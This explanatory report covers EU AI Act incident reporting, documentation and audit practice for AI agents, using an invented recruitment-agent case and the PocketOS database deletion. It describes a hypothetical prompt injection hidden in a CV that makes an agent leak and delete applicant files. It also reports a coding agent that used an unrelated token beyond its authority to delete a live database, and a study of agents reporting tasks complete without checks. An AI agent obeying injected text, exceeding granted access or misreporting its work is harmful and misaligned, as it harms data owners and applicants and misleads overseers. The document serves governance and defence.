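### Incidents involving the most capable models

The company behind the language model may have its own reporting duty. Article 55(1)(c) applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities as appropriate. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days. The Commission has published a separate template for these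 reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The scope of this duty is uncertain because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems. For models, the Commission's draft refers providers to the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legal commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

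The model company cannot see the employer's rejections, so an agent vendor that suspects the model should tell it promptly.

### When other laws require a report too

Suppose a bank uses the recruitment agent. An attacker hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent emails 300 applicants' files to an outside address and deletes the originals. The bank and the vendor could then have to file reports under four laws. Two of them, DORA for financial firms and NIS2 for companies in important sectors, concern cybersecurity.

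| Law | Who reports | First report | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | To the data protection authority within 72 hours of awareness | Notice to the applicants without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| DORA | The bank, if the incident is major | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | An update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report a month after the update |
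| NIS2 | The vendor, if the law covers it and the incident is significant | An early warning within 24 hours of awareness | A notification within 72 hours of awareness, and a final report a month after that |
| AI Act | The vendor, if this is a serious incident | At most 15 days after awareness, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | A complete report, if the first was partial |

Article 73(9) removes some duplication. If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This helps the vendor of a recruitment agent very little, since those are the incidents its product is most likely to cause. The Commission has promised to explain later how the reporting regimes interact. Until it does, the companies can at least keep one shared record of who knew what and when, because each deadline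 depends on those facts.

### Three weeks of wrongful rejections

In this invented case, the recruitment agent checks payroll certificates in an approved online register. On Monday 2 October 2028, the register starts showing which candidates took the exam under adapted conditions, such as extra time for someone with a visual impairment. Their certificates are worth the same as any other, but the agent interprets the new label, "adapted assessment", to mean that the qualification is incomplete.

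One applicant in 50 has such a certificate. Over three weeks, 1,500 people apply, and the agent rejects all 30 who have one. It would normally have invited a quarter of them, so the error adds only two or three rejections a week, far too few to noticeably change the weekly rejection rate. Recruiters approve the emails because their screen shows the agent's summary, "no full certificate", but not the register entry.

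| Date | What happens | Duty or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 23 October, 9.30 | A rejected applicant writes that she has the certificate and sat the exam with extra time | The employer assesses the complaint at once |
| 11.30 | A search of the log shows that the agent rejected 30 out of 30 people with the label | Awareness begins, at the latest |
| 12.00 | The head of recruitment suspends the agent, calls the vendor and then notifies the authority | Article 26(5), with 24 hours on the Commission's reading |
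| Tuesday 24 October | The vendor copies the agent's state, reproduces the fault and checks its other customers | Articles 20 and 73 |
| Wednesday 25 October | The vendor sends an initial report | Last day if the infringement is widespread |
| Monday 30 October | Recruiters finish rereading the 30 applications, and the employer writes to all 30 people | MANAGE 4.3, but not Article 73 |
| Tuesday 7 November | The vendor has already reported | The 15-day limit in an ordinary case |

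The complaint reveals the fault, and the log contains the wider pattern of 30 rejections in a row. If the agent had rejected these applicants at the same 75% rate as everyone else, the chance of that happening would have been 0.75^30, or about one in 5,600. By 11.30 the head of recruitment has enough facts to act on, even though no lawyer has yet called the pattern discrimination. EU law prohibits disability discrimination in hiring, so the rejections probably breach obligations that protect a fundamental right.

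The search works only because the software stored a copy of the register's reply. The employer exempts the 30 traces from routine deletion and keeps the approval records and the summaries that recruiters saw. The vendor preserves the version of the agent that made the decisions.

The employer finds the affected people by searching for the label, so it does not have to ask anyone about a disability. The list of names is still sensitive, because it suggests who has a disability. About seven or eight of the 30 should have had an interview. The employer can invite them if the posts are still open, but some posts will have been filled.

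On Tuesday the vendor runs its copy of the agent on an invented application, with and without the label, and the agent rejects only the labelled version. That makes a causal link at least reasonably likely, so the vendor must report immediately rather than use the remaining two weeks. If its other customers' logs show the same rejections in three member states, the two-day limit applies as well. The initial report on Wednesday meets that limit, even if the authority counts from Monday, when the employer became aware of the incident. The vendor informs the authority of the planned change before correcting how the agent reads the label.

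If the vendor had not answered the employer's call by Tuesday noon, the employer would have had to make the report itself. It would not need to report a personal data breach under the GDPR, because the data were neither lost nor exposed.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations. Its founder, Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while he still believed the data were lost. The hosting company, Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab.

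The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It searched for other credentials and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete anything in the account. The agent sent Railway one command to delete a storage volume, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

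On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

The records showed the exact command, the volume and that the token was valid, but not that anyone had authorised the deletion. Abdelwahab says Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for a developer or an automated script, requiring only a valid token. A record showing that the delegated authority covered only managing domains would have revealed that the deletion exceeded it, and a check against that record could have stopped the call.

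The records were also misleading about the damage. After the deletion, the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface, although Railway kept other copies off site. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the database and that Crane confirmed the data were back.

Why the agent deleted the data is the least certain part of the incident. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane presents this as a written confession, but it is weak evidence because the model generated it after the event, in reply to a question that assumed a mistake. A record of what the agent had read before it sent the command would be more reliable. The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit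 one, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process did not make the choice clear.

The AI Act would not have required a report under Article 73, because general coding is not a high-risk use in Annex III and the high-risk rules did not yet apply in April 2026. Even for a high-risk system, the loss would have required a report only if it counted as serious harm to property. Under the Commission's draft, this depends on whether the damage is permanent, what it costs and how it affects livelihoods and related businesses, but it is unclear whether data count as property. The disruption to the rental firms would support a report, although the recovery of the data would weigh against it. Article 55 could matter if the model has systemic risk, but it also covers only serious incidents.

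Other definitions are wider. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classifies the event as an AI incident because it harmed the company and its customers. The GDPR would also have applied if the database had held European customers' data. Losing access to personal data can be a breach even if access is later restored, so the rental firms might have had 72 hours to report it.

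Railway has since introduced a 48-hour delay before deletions through this route become final. If that delay had been in place in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion, and PocketOS would have had an outage of minutes or hours to record as an error.

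## Keeping documents current and testing the evidence

Railway's 48-hour delay was a sensible repair, but it also made every existing description of the deletion process wrong. The vendor of a high-risk agent likewise has to correct its documents after each repair or update, because an authority that looks into a rejection will read them alongside the logs.

### Which documents have to follow the agent

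From 2 December 2027, these documents have to match the recruitment agent as it runs:

| Document | Who keeps it | Event that should trigger an update | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Vendor | The log contains a model, tool or parser version that the document does not list | List of components, test reports, history of changes |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | Tests or monitoring reveal a different error rate, overall or for one group | Accuracy figures, known limits, oversight measures |
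| Risk management file (Article 9) | Vendor | The agent gains a data source, or a complaint reveals a new kind of harm | Risks, measures, judgement on the remaining risk |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Vendor | A change reaches customers without the required test, or a responsible person leaves | Procedures, test frequency, responsibilities |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers | The deployer uses the agent for a new group of people, or more often | Affected groups, risks, oversight, complaints procedure |

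In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 11 requires the vendor to write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include software versions, tools from other companies and how the vendor integrated them, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes the vendor has made over the system's life. A new version of the CV parser therefore makes the documentation outdated, even if the vendor has not changed its own code.

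The instructions for use must be correct as well as clear, and the employer must follow them. If the vendor declared that the agent wrongly rejects at most 3 per cent of qualified applicants, and later tests show that it rejects 5 per cent, the vendor must correct the instructions. The employer may then have to change the alarm it set at the old figure, so it should record when it received each version and who read it.

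Article 9(2)(c) links the risk file to monitoring by requiring the vendor to evaluate risks that emerge from post-market data. The employer's finding that the agent could not verify forklift licences may therefore belong in the vendor's file, even though the agent broke no rule. The file covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The employer needs its own list for other risks, such as recruiters sharing a password.

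A vendor should change its quality management system when a procedure fails. For example, an engineer might rewrite the agent's instructions and release them without running the 200 test applications, because the procedure requires tests only for changes to code. An ordinary model update should not require a change to the system, which should already describe how the vendor handles updates.

The final text of the 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the next size up, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create. Article 17 already scaled the effort required, but not the level of protection, to a company's size, and the amendment now expressly mentions these smaller companies.

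### When a deployer has to assess fundamental rights

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys a recruitment agent therefore has to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer that uses the same agent does not.

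The council has to describe how it will use the agent, for how long and how often, which groups of people the agent is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It also has to describe the human oversight and what it will do if a risk occurs, including how people can complain. This duty applies to the first use. Under Article 27(2), the council must update the information if it "considers" that any of these elements has changed.

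That wording makes the update depend on somebody noticing a change. Suppose the council first uses the agent to hire office staff and a year later also uses it to hire care workers, many of whom trained abroad. The affected groups and the risks have changed, but a check for new software versions would miss this because the software is the same. The council can instead trigger the review when an administrator activates the agent for a new type of post.

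The council must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment. Article 27 does not specify whether the council must also send updates, so it would be wise to ask. The 2026 amendment lets the council refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. A private employer will probably need that data protection assessment too, and can use the same triggers to review it.

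### Finding outdated documents automatically

Software can detect many of these events by comparing, every night, the versions in the event log with those in the technical documentation, and the agent's actions with the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend. On 1 March, the log would have shown parser 5.2 while the documentation still listed the previous version. From this mismatch, the vendor would have learned on the first day that its customers were using a parser it had never tested, though not that pages were missing.

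One event rarely affects every document. If the model company replaces its model, the vendor needs a new version number and new test reports in the technical documentation, and perhaps new accuracy figures in the instructions. The risk file changes only if the tests reveal a new or larger risk. The Act does not set a number of days for these updates. A vendor can set a rule to update the documents before releasing its own changes and within, say, five working days of a supplier's change.

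The vendor also has to keep the old versions. An authority investigating a rejection from March needs the documentation that applied in March, which is lost if engineers overwrite the file with each release. If the vendor sells the same software for years, it is unclear which sale starts the ten-year retention period in Article 18, so it is safe to count from the last one. Member states have to decide how the documents stay available if the vendor goes bankrupt.

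### What an authority may demand

Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can require the vendor to supply all the information and documentation needed to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements. The documents must be in an official EU language that the member state chooses and the authority easily understands. A Polish vendor with customers in Portugal may therefore need Portuguese documents. The authority can also get access to the logs the vendor controls.

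Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, as far as it needs them for its work. The vendor may have to provide this access remotely. For the recruitment agent, these data sets include the invented applications that the vendor uses as tests. The model company holds the model's training data. If a national authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Within 30 days, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant.

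Source code has more protection. Under Article 74(13), the authority can see it only after making a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests and audits based on the data and documentation have not been enough. The agent's written instructions to the model are harder to classify, because they are plain text but determine much of what the software does. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic and main design choices, so a vendor should expect to explain these instructions even if the authority does not request source code.

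Articles 21 and 74(12) apply to providers. The employer has a general duty under Article 26(12) to cooperate with authorities. An equality body that suspects discrimination gets its information through the market surveillance authority, which may request it from the vendor or the employer. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the agent.

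The AI Office has more detailed powers over systems it supervises, such as a recruitment agent sold by the company that made the agent's underlying model. According to the Council's text, its officials may copy records, seal premises and ask staff for explanations during an inspection. Because the AI Office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, staff should say that a record is missing instead of filling the gap from memory.

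### A retrieval drill

A company can find out in advance which records are missing by running a retrieval drill. Someone chooses one past application, reconstructs what happened from the records alone, times the work and lists what they could not find. This person should not be one of the engineers who built the log, and should start with what a complainant would supply, usually a name and a date.

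In this invented drill from June 2029, the employer's lawyer draws one of March's rejections at random:

| Question | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which trace belongs to this applicant? | 10 minutes | Found |
| What did the agent read? | 25 minutes | Parser output found, but the applicant has since replaced her CV and the original is gone |
| Which versions ran? | 5 minutes | Found |
| Which rules allowed the email? | 40 minutes | Rule numbers found, but not the text of one rule |
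| Who approved the rejection? | 10 minutes | Found |
| What was on the recruiter's screen? | 20 minutes | Found |
| Did the email arrive? | 15 minutes | Yes, but the email company took three days to answer |
| Which technical documentation applied? | 30 minutes | The vendor could supply only the current version |

The work took 2 hours and 35 minutes, and three of the eight answers were incomplete or missing. Each gap needs a fix and someone responsible for it. The employer can preserve the CV that the agent used, the vendor's engineers can stop overwriting old rules, and its product manager can archive the documentation at each release. The three-day wait is a problem because a report of a widespread infringement is due within two days. The vendor could send an incomplete report, but negotiating faster access would be better.

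A single drill gives a poor estimate of how many traces are incomplete. If 117 of 2,000 traces lack a link, as in the earlier calculation, a drill on one randomly chosen trace has about a 6 per cent chance of picking an incomplete one. Twelve monthly drills have only about a 51 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.9415^12). Automated reconciliation is better at counting broken links, but it cannot show whether a person can use the records, which is what the drill tests.

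A complete reconstruction may still be wrong. To test this, an engineer can invent an application, privately note what happened to it, and ask the lawyer to explain the outcome. If the agent misread a date and she concludes that the applicant lacked experience, the records were complete but led her to the wrong explanation. It also helps to include an application near the end of its retention period and one that involved the scheduling sub-agent, because recent and simple cases make the records look better than they are.

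### Why records have to start early

The best argument for collecting evidence continuously is that an auditor cannot later reconstruct history that the software discarded or failed to capture. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) make this argument in *Soei*, writing that "Governance evidence has to exist at the time of the action." Their prototype, also called Soei, records what coding agents do and checks it against what the agents report. They conclude that a company has to install such a system before it gives agents more autonomy.

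One study examined 45 sessions of one developer using a coding agent in VS Code from April to October 2026. Some monitoring tools reload only the first 2 MiB of a session's history after a restart. Only six of the 45 transcripts exceeded that limit, but the excess made up 48.1 per cent of all the data. A limit that seems generous for a typical session can therefore leave out most of a long one, and long sessions may be the ones an investigator most needs.

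The requests in a log can also differ from what happened. Of 3,548 requests to edit files, 40 never succeeded, so a tool that recorded edits when the agent requested them would have listed 40 changes that were never made. An auditor reading the log months later would have had trouble telling them from real changes.

This argument seems to apply to a recruitment agent too, but it does not mean that a company should store everything. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Their prototype avoids storing such secrets by leaving out the content of messages and commands. The recruitment agent's log cannot leave out all of that content, because an investigator may need the email itself.

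Continuous records also let software search all 24,000 tool calls from a month once somebody knows what to look for, whereas an auditor has time to check only a sample.

Khan and Kumar K S measured how often evidence was missing, but did not test whether better evidence leads to better decisions. They propose an experiment in which at least 16 developers would review old sessions containing planted false reports of finished work. The researchers would count how many false reports each developer accepted with and without Soei's display. Their results so far are a good reason to record evidence early, but do not prove that companies with more records make fewer mistakes.

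### What periodic audits add

The company that builds the dashboard usually also chooses what appears on it, and the AI Act does little to correct this for recruitment agents. Under Article 43(2) and Annex VI, the vendor checks its own quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. This process does not involve a notified body, the outside assessor that some other high-risk systems need. The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment systems, but for now an employer that wants an independent opinion has to commission one or require it in the contract.

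An outsider can also ask whether the measures are the right ones. In the Soei study, for example, Khan and Kumar K S wrote software rules to decide whether the agent had checked its work after its last edit to the code. The first version classified 42.1 per cent of the stretches of work that changed code as unchecked. Khan read a random sample of 30 of these and found that ten had been checked, often in ways the rules did not recognise. After several revisions, the figure fell to 25.1 per cent, and a correction for the remaining errors brought it to 23.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 17.1 to 35.7 per cent.

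The agent's behaviour stayed the same throughout, and only the measure improved, because a person had compared it with the underlying records. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the error. However, Khan was checking rules from his own study, so even this check was not an independent audit.

Agents also need to be assessed before release, when they have no operating history. Continuous evidence about the recruitment agent becomes available only once it handles a real applicant, and that applicant should not be used to test it. Article 9(8) therefore requires tests against thresholds the vendor defined beforehand.

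After releasing an agent, a company that can't afford to set up both record-keeping and auditing at first should start with record-keeping, because it can hire an auditor later but can't go back and record what it missed. The auditor should then spend less time counting log entries, which software does better, and more time looking for what the dashboard leaves out.

### How a passing dashboard hides failure

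A dashboard may report an agent's claim that a task is complete as if it were a verified result. In the Soei study, the agent marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files for them, but in 186 cases (57.8 per cent) no check ran between the edit and the mark. A dashboard that counted completed tasks would have shown all 322 as done. The other 136 are also uncertain, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed.

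These figures come from one developer and one product and exclude tests he ran by hand outside the agent, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere. The same mistake is easy to make in recruitment. Suppose the agent writes "certificate checked" on 400 applications in a month, but the log contains only 310 lookups in the register. A dashboard that counts the notes would overstate the number of checks by 90.

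A control can also skip some applications. Suppose 300 of the month's 2,000 applicants photograph their CVs, and the page check cannot count the pages in a photograph. If the other 1,700 files all pass, the dashboard can accurately report "100 per cent passed" even though 15 per cent of applicants did not have their page count checked. The dashboard should show the number of files checked next to the number that passed, and the policy check should hold any rejections it could not test.

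A dashboard with no alarms can mean either that there were no problems to catch or that the control has stopped working. The vendor can test the control every morning by submitting a made-up two-page CV and removing one page from the parser's output. If the software does not hold the rejection, the control has failed.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor chooses 300 applications at random, examines them carefully and finds no breach. The true rate could still be above zero. If p is the share of applications with a breach, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

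(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The limit is about 1 per cent, or about 20 of the month's 2,000 applications. If all 300 come from that month, the auditor has already seen 15 per cent of the applications, so the limit falls slightly, to 18. For any large clean sample, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

The auditor must also be able to recognise a breach. If she notices only 80 per cent of breaches, the limit rises to about 1.2 per cent, or 25 applications. She will probably notice even fewer if the file contains the agent's summary but not the original CV.

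The storage plan described earlier preserves ten complete files a month, or 60 in six months. If all 60 are clean, the upper limit is 4.9 per cent, or about 580 of the 12,000 applications. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, which is still about 120 applications, the employer would have to preserve 50 files a month, or 300 in six months. The auditor would need 30 hours to read them at six minutes each.

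That may be an acceptable result for small errors, such as a misspelled name. It is of little use for a failure that happens once a month and does great harm, such as an email that sends one applicant's medical letter to another. A sample of 300 from the month's 2,000 applications has only a 15 per cent chance of including the one affected. To be 95 per cent confident that such failures affect no more than one application in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 applications, or every application for 15 months, and find no failures. Agents also change, so by then the first results might describe software that is no longer in use.

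The employer can learn more by choosing cases according to the possible harm. If the agent sends 15 emails a month after reading health details, a recruiter can read all 15. The vendor can also run 20 invented applications with medical letters through the agent and try to make it disclose the letters. If the policy check stops all 20 attempts, the vendor knows that the check works against those attempts. The vendor cannot use this result to calculate how often a real applicant's letter will leak, because it chose the attempts itself.
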